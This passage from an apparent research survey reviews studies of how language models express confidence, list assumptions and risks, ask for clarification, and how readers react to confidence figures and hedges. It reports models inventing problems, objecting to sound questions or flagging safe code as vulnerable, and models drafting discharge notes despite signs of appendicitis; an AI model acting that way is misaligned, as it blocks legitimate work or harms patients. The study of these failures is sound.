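| HotpotQA | Multi-answer RLCR | 19% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Programs | Single-answer RLCR | 27% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Programs | Multi-answer RLCR | 48% | 0.37 | 0.38 |

As intended, the lists contained more right answers than three separate replies from the single-answer model, and they used less than half as much text. But calibration of the first answer improved only for programs, where accuracy also rose a lot. For diagnosis, calibration was already excellent, and the first answer was right less often.

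On HotpotQA, calibration got much worse. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among its three answers only 27% of the time. Puri and colleagues had allowed totals below 100%, but the model didn't learn to give them.

Giving models an explicit place to put the missing probability might help. Wang and colleagues also trained models with a version of RLCR, but kept "None of the above" on the list for open-ended questions. Qwen3-4B's ECE on those questions was 0.09 after this training, compared with 0.25 after single-answer RLCR. The two studies differ in other ways, so the extra option may not fully explain the gap. In the buyer's case, the list of possible delivery dates would include "the part never arrives".

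### Several estimates of the same probability

A model can also give several estimates of one probability, such as 85%, 90% and 95% for delivery by 1 March. Unlike with alternative delivery dates, raising one of these estimates doesn't require lowering another. Any benefit would have to come from averaging them, as when a person guesses twice and takes the midpoint.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this in a November study whose main hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. The direct prompt asked for one number. The multiple prompt asked the model for five estimates and a weight for how likely each was, with the weights adding up to 1. Jhang scored the weighted average of the five estimates.

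In one item, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a man described as a keen birdwatcher drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%, almost the same as its single answer.

The items came from research on human biases. They tested whether models:

- let an irrelevant number influence an estimate;
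- misjudge how predictable an event was after learning that it happened;
- neglect how common something is when interpreting a test result;
- rate two things together as likelier than one of them alone;
- favour an option because it is the default.

Of 45 planned tests, some of which didn't compare the two prompts, 11 showed an effect that remained after checks for missing answers. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened, and so should have given it a probability of about 100%, asking for five estimates increased its average error by 10.7 points. The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

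A follow-up experiment, also preregistered, used problems with a calculable right answer. Four other models solved problems that required Bayes' rule, and "framing" problems that described the same facts in terms of success or failure. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Prompt | Bayes' rule | Framing | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
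| Work through the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights raised all three errors by 2 to 4 points compared with asking for estimates alone. Compared with a single estimate, weighted estimates were worse on Bayes' rule but better on framing. Only one model, Gemma 4 26B, drove the framing improvement, and the framing error rose by an average of 2.8 points across the other three. Telling the models to do the arithmetic worked best on every measure.

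Using the weights did no harm in itself. When Jhang averaged the same estimates with and without them, the errors differed by less than 0.1 points. But asking for weights seems to have changed which estimates the models produced.

The follow-up also included problems with three options, exactly one of which could be true. Normalising helped here, with an average error of 7.4 points when the model gave the three probabilities freely and Jhang normalised them afterwards, compared with 8.7 when the model had to make them add up to 100% itself. Rating each option in a separate call gave an error of 7.0, which wasn't significantly better than 7.4. Separate calls may matter more for obscure facts, where models are suggestible, than in these problems, where the separate ratings already added up to almost exactly 100% on average.

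Asking for several estimates makes models' answers less extreme. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang gave models a short scene and a conclusion, then added a sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. When asked for five weighted estimates, all 15 model set-ups gave fewer answers at the ends of the scale. But in many of them, the added sentence also shifted the probability by up to 13.7 points less. The items have no correct probabilities, so this could be appropriate caution or a failure to use the evidence.

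### Questions with several correct answers

Normalising makes confidence too low when more than one answer can be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model 20 times for a headache drug that doesn't need a prescription. The answer is acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, so 18 of the 20 answers are right. Yet a method that measures agreement would give acetaminophen a confidence of only 30%.

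To measure the problem, they wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as asking for someone who won a particular award between two dates. For Llama 3.1 70B, the questions got easier as the number of correct answers grew, but most measures of confidence fell:

| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 62% |
| Confidence with one stated answer | 95% | 92% |
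| Confidence with top-k prompting | 82% | 57% |
| Agreement between repeated samples | 51% | 36% |

Top-k prompting looks almost perfectly calibrated on the questions with six correct answers, but only because splitting the probability between answers happened to cancel out the model's overconfidence. Most methods became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the test mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers. The effect was stronger in larger models, probably because they can produce more of the correct answers and switch between them. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement between samples fell by 15 points for the 70B model and 6 points for the 8B model.

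The proposed remedy is to add up the probabilities of the model's likely answers instead of using only the highest. It outperformed the other methods on mixed questions, but it needs token probabilities. The total would also be the wrong measure for the buyer's delivery date, because it gives the chance that the right date is somewhere on the list, and she needs the chance of one particular date.

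### When a list carries information

Only one delivery date can be right, but several risks in a structured answer can usually occur together. Customs can be slow in the same week that dockworkers strike. If the model gives slow customs a 30% chance and a strike 10%, those figures don't have to add up to 100%, and normalising them to 75% and 25% would be a serious mistake. Normalising makes sense only when exactly one item on the list can be true.

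She should also check that the answers differ. "By 1 March", "on time" and "before the end of February" are nearly the same forecast, and treating them as competing answers would needlessly lower the confidence in all three. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed the check for overlapping answers, the expected calibration error of their normalised ratings for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.17 to 0.36, which was worse than not normalising.

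Even a list of genuine alternatives can amount to a single guess, for example if the model gives 60%, 30% and 10% to the same three periods for every supplier. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, models generally listed more alternatives when they were less confident, as they should if their lists are informative.

The buyer can use past deliveries to compare the AUROC of "by 1 March" with and without the list, and to check that asking for a list hasn't made the first answer less accurate. For the parts that came late, she can also count how often they arrived in the period the model had rated second. If they arrived in that period no more often than in the one it had rated last, the alternatives added no useful information.

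## Checking whether the listed assumptions and risks are the ones that matter

The buyer wants a list both to get a better number and to know what to check before 1 March. Even a careful-looking list won't help her decide what to check if it leaves out the assumption that fails.

### Three tests for a list

*Coverage* is the share of actual failures whose cause was on the list. *Relevance* is how much the answer would change if an item were false. *Specificity* is whether an item is about this question or would fit almost any question.

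Suppose the model lists four items for the supplier, and the buyer knows why 20 earlier deliveries were late. She can score the list in three steps:

1. **Coverage:** match the main cause of each late delivery to an item on the list.
2. **Relevance:** estimate the chance of delivery if the item is true and if it is false, then use the earlier formula, q(1 − q)(a − b)², to see how much checking it would improve her expected Brier score.
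3. **Specificity:** ask the model the same question about ten other suppliers and count how often the item comes up again.

| Item | Late deliveries it explains | Gain from checking it | Other suppliers with the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs clears the shipment within five days | 12 of 20 | 0.076 | 4 of 10 |
| Dockworkers may strike before 1 March | 3 of 20 | 0.030 | 9 of 10 |
| Unforeseen events may cause delays | No credit | Nothing to check | 10 of 10 |
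| The supplier's export licence expires on 20 February | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The specific risks listed explain 15 of the 20 late deliveries, so coverage is 75%. Of the other five, four came from steel shortages and one has no known cause. "Unforeseen events" gets no credit because it would explain every late delivery, and a model could then score 100% by listing nothing else.

The steel shortage is a risk *missing* from the list, so it can be found only through the coverage test or by a reader who knows the supplier.

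The specificity test identifies "unforeseen events" as a *boilerplate* risk. The strike is a less obvious case. It matters for this delivery, but the model also listed it for suppliers that deliver by road, so the buyer can't learn anything about this supplier from seeing it listed here. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) cites studies with a similar pattern, in which models asked for the risks of an AI system often defaulted to privacy and bias and overlooked risks specific to the system's use.

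The licence is an *invented* risk, because this supplier doesn't need one. It passes the specificity test, and if the buyer asked the model whether the answer depends on the licence, the reply would probably be a firm yes. The buyer can discover that the risk is invented only by checking the facts, in this case by phoning the supplier.

Asking a second model to review the list may not reveal what is missing. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, had four small models judge worked solutions to maths problems, some with a necessary step deleted and some with an invented fact added. The largest judge rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. Accepting some solutions with a deleted step is defensible, since a reader can often fill in the step.

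### Do models list what their answers depend on?

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested this on data analysis. One task was to predict a child's risk of harm if hotline workers don't investigate a report. The records include children who were investigated, and the investigation may have lowered their risk. One solution is to fit the model only to children who weren't investigated, but this assumes that they are comparable to investigated children with the same recorded features.

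When the prompt told models to use this method, nearly all of them wrote suitable code. But only 2.4% of the sound analyses from six older models named any assumption the method needs, compared with 21.1% from five newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on the child-welfare task, where 29 of its 30 responses named an assumption.

An answer could mention a problem without accounting for it. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned that past decisions affect the records but included code that didn't account for this, though most of those responses warned about the limitation. A plain description of the setting and how people would use the predictions fixed the code in 448 of 450 responses across three subjects. The buyer should therefore tell the model that she is deciding whether to pay for a backup order.

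*AssumptionMiner* (2026), which extracts hidden assumptions from AI-written code, distinguishes between asking what might matter and finding out what the model actually decided. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, measured how far apart those can be. They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's own forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. For each of 59 college basketball games, they did the following:

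1. A model read scouting reports and predicted which questions its forecasts would disagree on.
2. The same model made nine separate forecasts of the game.
3. It compared every pair of forecasts and extracted the facts on which they took different sides.
4. A second model grouped questions that meant the same thing, to see how many groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes.

Only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Shuffling the two labels at random would have given 39.2%, so the predicted cruxes differed systematically from the actual ones. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts actually differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. Extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast gave 18.8%, which was closer to the 25.1% expected from random shuffling.

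The buyer can use a simple version of this method by asking her question in several new conversations and noting where the reasons differ. But like other uses of repeated sampling, this misses any mistake the model makes every time. The forecasting models were also small, and the study didn't measure which cruxes mattered most.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested relevance against real events. For each of 293 prediction-market questions, eight models proposed a smaller question that should be settled within a 30-day window. The score was how far the market price moved around the time that smaller question was settled. It estimates this quantity, measured in bits:

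value of information = H(p) − [q × H(a) + (1 − q) × H(b)]

The function H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty, and p is the overall probability. With the buyer's customs figures, the value is 0.855 − (0.7 × 0.469 + 0.3 × 0.881) = 0.26 bits. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. More capable models did better, so current ones may score higher.

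Small differences in wording mattered a lot. For the market on whether stolen Louvre jewels would be returned, one model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, but the charges four days later added almost nothing (0.002 bits). For the buyer, "customs has cleared the shipment by 20 February" is a better item than "customs goes smoothly".

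Past failures can directly test whether a model lists the risks that matter, provided it can't simply recall them. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) described the decision behind Volkswagen's emissions scandal to a model without names or dates. The model missed the legal and reputational risks in its first reply and raised them only after a simulation of the consequences. This is one case, and a model might recognise such a famous scandal anyway. The buyer's own late deliveries would make a better test.

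### Answering when information is missing

Doctors use the term *premature closure* for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, looked for it in five models. They took 500 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and 490 from African medical schools, and removed the correct option from half of each set. The models could decline to answer. The table shows how often they chose one of the remaining wrong options, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one telling them to abstain unless highly confident:

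| Model | US questions, ordinary | US questions, cautious | African questions, ordinary | African questions, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The cautious prompt cut the average from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Apart from Grok 3, it lowered the models' accuracy on the intact questions by only about one percentage point.

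The study's test on realistic health conversations is closer to the buyer's problem because it involves missing information rather than a missing option. When a question lacked necessary details but didn't sound dangerous, the models answered without asking for them 73% to 96% of the time. When an incomplete question sounded urgent, they failed to urge the patient to seek care in only 5% to 36% of cases. The models seem to respond much more reliably to signs of danger than to missing information, and a question about a delivery date contains no signs of danger.

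Here too, a model's answer could mention a risk but not account for it. One query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and requested discharge notes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 complied under both prompts, sometimes while listing appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis.

Models do fairly well once they detect a flaw in a request. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eleven models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, such as a request for a large-print book from a catalogue that doesn't record font size. On average, the models detected 51.5% of the flaws without prompting. GPT-5.5 detected 59.6% and usually identified the cause of those it detected. The models did worst on requests that left out necessary details.

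Measuring only accuracy can miss this failure. *RealFin* (2026) removes a necessary condition from finance questions and notes that a model can still give the expected answer if its unstated assumption happens to match the deleted condition. The buyer could likewise get a correct "yes" from a model that assumed the wrong shipping route.

### False premises and invented problems

A question can also contain an untrue claim. Madiraju found that models were less likely to object to an unsupported claim when they could use it. When a model was asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, it replied that the passage didn't give the number. But when it was told that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants, it calculated a total of 4,800 inhabitants. Four small models objected 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the added claim contained a usable number. Calculating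 with a figure the user supplied is reasonable, but a good structured answer would list the figure as an assumption.

Telling a model to look for false premises can make it invent them. In a test by Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, two small models answered real questions from an internet forum, half of which contained a false assumption. With an ordinary prompt, neither model objected to any of them. When told to point out false assumptions, they did this:

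| Model | Objected to false premises | Objected to sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 78% |

Llama objected to one sound question by claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, isn't an antibiotic. The instruction made the models object more often without making them much better at distinguishing false premises from sound questions. Wagner then used a signal from Llama's internal activations to decide when to apply the instruction. With this method, Llama objected to only 14% of sound questions, but it also objected to only 42% of false premises. Users of commercial services can't use this method, and the models' ordinary answer confidence was no substitute, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58 across five models.

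Much larger models also report problems that aren't there. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, general-purpose frontier models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of safe pieces of code as vulnerable, compared with 9.7% for the specialised model.

Without such instructions, models more often accept a false premise than object to a sound question. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises as if nothing were wrong, but declined 0.7% of 150 sound ones. Any test of a list should include sound questions, because a model that objects to everything will catch every false premise.

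### When to ask and when to assume

Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't ask what the user meant. In *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1. When the models were asked whether an ambiguous question was ambiguous, their accuracy was often 60% to 80%. In normal use, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so only about 5% of the time.

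Older models couldn't reliably recognise ambiguity, but their answers contained clues to it. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B repeatedly list every plausible answer to a question, then used a small statistical model to judge from the lists whether the question was ambiguous. For example, "Who is the original artist of Sound of Silence?" might produce both Simon & Garfunkel and Dami Im, who released a different song with a similar title. On one set of questions, this method was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 47.0% when Llama directly answered yes or no.

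A single confidence figure can't tell a model whether to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks an AI shopping agent to "find me a shirt". The agent may have low confidence because many shirts look suitable, in which case it should choose carefully. Or it may not know the size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step:

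- **Action confidence:** how likely the next action is to help complete the task as the agent understands it.
- **Request uncertainty:** how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details).

In the two-number method, the agent asks for clarification when its uncertainty about the request reaches a set threshold. Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The agents were scored using F1, which rewards asking when details are missing and penalises unnecessary questions. On household tasks, the two-number method scored 73% higher on average than having the agent report a single confidence figure. It had the best score for all five models on shopping tasks and for four of the five on household tasks.

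Whether the model should ask the buyer a question or state an assumption also depends on whether her answer could change her decision. Suppose a backup order costs $2,000 and a late part costs $10,000, so a backup is worthwhile if the chance of a late delivery is above 20%. "Deliver by 1 March" might mean that the part reaches the port or that it reaches her factory. If the chance of on-time delivery is 90% for the port and 72% for the factory, she needs a backup only if she means the factory, so the model should ask. If the chances are 90% and 85%, she doesn't need a backup under either meaning, so the model can pick one and state it as an assumption.

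Asking also makes sense only if she knows the answer. She knows where she needs the part but not how long customs will take. The model should look up the customs time if it can, and otherwise list it as an assumption.

### Do hedging words match the model's uncertainty?

Many lists express likelihood in words instead of numbers, such as "a strike is possible" or "customs will probably be quick". People interpret these words differently, but a model might still use them consistently in its own way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. It used repeated sampling to estimate a model's internal confidence in each sentence, then averaged the estimates for each hedge the model used.

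Each hedge reflected a fairly consistent level of confidence within one set of questions but not across sets. Using the average confidence behind each hedge to predict GPT-5's internal confidence gave an average error of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different set. Different hedges also had similar averages, so the choice of "possible" over "probable" conveyed little about the model's confidence.

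Much of the useful information came from whether the model hedged at all. When the researchers ranked Qwen3-32B's hedges by the model's internal confidence, the rankings for different sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So if a list calls a strike "possible" and a customs delay "likely", the buyer has only weak evidence that the model is more confident about the delay.

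*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to reason step by step didn't by itself make their wording better match their internal confidence. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly didn't help reasoning models.

It isn't clear what an answer's wording should match. Gani and colleagues measured internal confidence in three ways. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, the averages were 0.82 using its internal states, 0.70 using repeated sampling and 0.61 using token probabilities. Its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness. The model got only 11% of the questions right, so wording that matched one of the three confidence measures could still mislead a reader about the final answer.

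## How readers take confidence figures and caveats

When the buyer reads "Yes, 90%", she won't necessarily end up 90% sure. She may discount the figure because it comes from an AI, or feel surer than that because the answer looks thorough. Researchers measure such reactions in at least four ways:

- **Trust:** how reliable people say the AI or its answer is.
- **Agreement:** how often their final answer is the same as the AI's.
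- **Checking:** whether they open links or search for themselves.
- **Accuracy:** how often their final answer is right.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, similarly separates scepticism, verification and reliance. The distinction matters because lower trust isn't always an improvement. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better on questions it got right and worse on questions it got wrong. A caveat that lowers trust in every answer will therefore help when the answer is wrong and hurt when it is right. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) also points out that chatbot users can often cross-check a fact in moments, so some may do it routinely rather than out of distrust.

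### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Most answers come with no confidence figure, so readers have to guess how likely they are to be right. Steyvers and colleagues had 122 people read ordinary explanations from older OpenAI and Google models and estimate the probability that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, the models were right only about half the time, but people mostly gave high probabilities. The models' internal confidence was much better calibrated than the readers' estimates.

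The gap is probably smaller in everyday use. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the test included more wrong answers than a typical user would see. Someone used to a model that is usually right would look overconfident in this test.

People also seem to read an answer without a hedge as certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on openings like "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and on plain ones like "The answer is" about as often. When the opening was a clear hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The experiment was early and very small, but it suggests that the buyer would read a bare "Yes" much like "I'm certain".

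The mere availability of an answer can change whether people admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The table shows how often they declined when no money was at stake:

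| Experiment | People | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prewritten wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: also asked for confidence | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3: reminders of any money at stake | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice appears automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

In experiment 2, with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Money helped a little, as participants with access to AI asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when it was at stake. But they still declined only 2% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% of the time for those without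 AI.

Advice reduced accuracy in these experiments because the researchers deliberately used a model that almost always got the questions wrong. The frontier models they checked were frequently right on all but the hardest question. People should say "I don't know" less often when they have good advice, but these participants had little way of telling whether the advice was good and answered anyway, which is worrying. Marcoccia and colleagues compared advice with no advice, so their results don't show whether stating an assumption or risk would have made people more willing to say "I don't know".

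### Longer answers and stronger beliefs

Answers that state assumptions and risks are longer than single confident answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", in about 9 words. People's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version.

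The experiment doesn't show whether a list of assumptions and risks would have the same effect. Most of the added text explained why the answer was right, whereas a list of risks explains why it might be wrong. The expression of certainty also came at the start of each explanation, where it was easy to notice, so a caveat at the end of a long answer might have less effect.

People's beliefs became more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But the researchers assigned the wording without regard to that confidence and picked out the matching cases afterward, so nobody in the study used a system that consistently matched the two. A reader who always saw matched wording might learn to use it better, or might stop noticing it.

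The study also shows why greater doubt didn't lead to better answers. People went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, but keeping the model's answers would have made them right 39% of the time.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

A caveat can be phrased as the model's own doubt or as a general lack of clarity. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested both phrasings with 404 people, who answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any resources. The AI answered four of the questions correctly. One group saw its answers without caveats. Two other groups saw caveats on half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A fourth group had no AI.

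| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to trust and use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Reported doing their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

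The no-AI figure for agreement is how often people arrived at the AI's answer on their own. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges, which structured answers tend to use ("a strike is possible"), did not. But the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the case for first-person wording is weaker than it first appears. People in the first-person group were more likely to put the uncertainty down to the AI's limitations (21% compared with 7%), which may have given them more reason to check.

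The accuracy gain depends heavily on how bad the AI was. The researchers hedged answers at random, so a hedge said nothing about whether an answer was right. It simply made people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions the AI got right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions it got wrong. If r is the share of questions the AI gets right, the overall change in percentage points is:

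change = 8.4 × (1 − r) − 3.0 × r

This is zero when r is about 0.74. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, random hedges would make people about 2 points less accurate. The underlying figures are imprecise, so the break-even point could be quite different, but the direction makes sense. The better the model, the more its hedges need to fall on its wrong answers.

### What "90%" means to the reader

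People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. *When Should I Trust This?* includes interviews with eight AI users who looked at mock-ups of confidence indicators. Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

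The last reading could cost the buyer a lot, because if she thinks "90%" means the model has confirmed the customs schedule, she won't phone the broker. A line such as "about nine in ten forecasts like this come true; I have not checked with customs" would prevent that misunderstanding, provided both parts are true.

Probability words are even vaguer than figures. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 probability words and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

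Even that 37% is misleading, because people tend to read "possible" as either close to zero or close to 50%. One buyer who reads "a strike is possible" might therefore ignore the strike, while another might order a backup immediately.

It also matters whether a model words something as an assumption or as a risk. The percentages people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85 on average, and those models assign add up to about 96, while exact opposites would add up to 100. For example, if people read "customs will likely clear the shipment in time" as a 70% chance of clearance, they would read "unlikely" as 15%, so "a customs delay is unlikely" would imply an 85% chance. Readers would then think the shipment 15 points safer under the risk wording, although the model may mean the same thing by both. The averages come from words judged largely on their own, so the difference in a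 real answer could be larger or smaller.

Using a table of human meanings to turn a model's hedges into numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built such a table for 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. The resulting numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. They got better results by fitting each phrase's value to how often the model was right when it used that phrase. Like recalibrating numerical confidence, this requires a record of past answers.

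A single average also hides how widely readers differ in interpreting a hedge. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a study of seven languages, therefore asks people for a range of confidence for each hedge and fits a distribution to their replies. Most buyers would find it simpler to have the model write its confidence as a number next to the hedge.

### Confidence labels and general warnings

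*When Should I Trust This?* also reports the largest recent experiment on confidence indicators. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with confidence wording, or nothing. The confidence indicators were high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

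Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The gap between ratings of wrong and right answers was almost identical (3.62 versus 3.77). An arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Some of the errors were easy to find. For example, the wrong physics answer calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing force by mass.

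Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. This is weaker evidence against indicators than it may seem, because by then people no longer needed them. The buyer, by contrast, has to decide about the backup order before she knows when the part will arrive. The more serious limitation is that the experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, without anyone having to check anything or make a decision.

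A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can't help readers tell good answers from bad ones if it appears under every answer. Like a model that always gives 70% confidence, it may still correct their average level of belief. Villavicencio and colleagues cite some evidence for this effect, a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

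People who know that AI makes mistakes still accept some of them. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw no uncertainty information agreed with the AI on about half of the questions it got wrong, even though many of them said they checked answers because AI is often inaccurate. In the screenshot experiment, all the medical answers advised people to consult a healthcare professional, including the one that gave a dangerously high dose. People rated the medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others, but this could be due to the subject rather than the advice.

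### When a breakdown replaces checking

Villavicencio and colleagues tested the display closest to a structured answer. A model split its answer into a central claim and a set of arguments, labelled each argument as supporting or attacking the claim, and gave each one a percentage. One group could explore these in a diagram. Other groups saw one percentage for the whole answer, shading on the words where the model's confidence was lowest, or no uncertainty information. Each group had 48 people, and the AI was wrong on four of the eight questions.

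| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Supporting and opposing arguments | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

The arguments made people less sure of their own answers, but these people also checked less than those who saw no uncertainty information. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One person said the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

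Shaded words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI, but people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

It isn't clear that checking less harmed these people. The questions were hard enough that a web search often didn't settle them, and one participant who reported checking carefully still got half of them wrong. People who saw the arguments also checked more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so their checking was fairly well targeted. The buyer has more to lose by not checking, because a call to the customs broker could tell her exactly what she needs to know.

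The percentages came straight from a small model without any correction, so better ones might have helped more. But another experiment also suggests that reasons for doubt have less effect than hoped. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and how much they said they relied on the AI didn't differ significantly either. They were, however, more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

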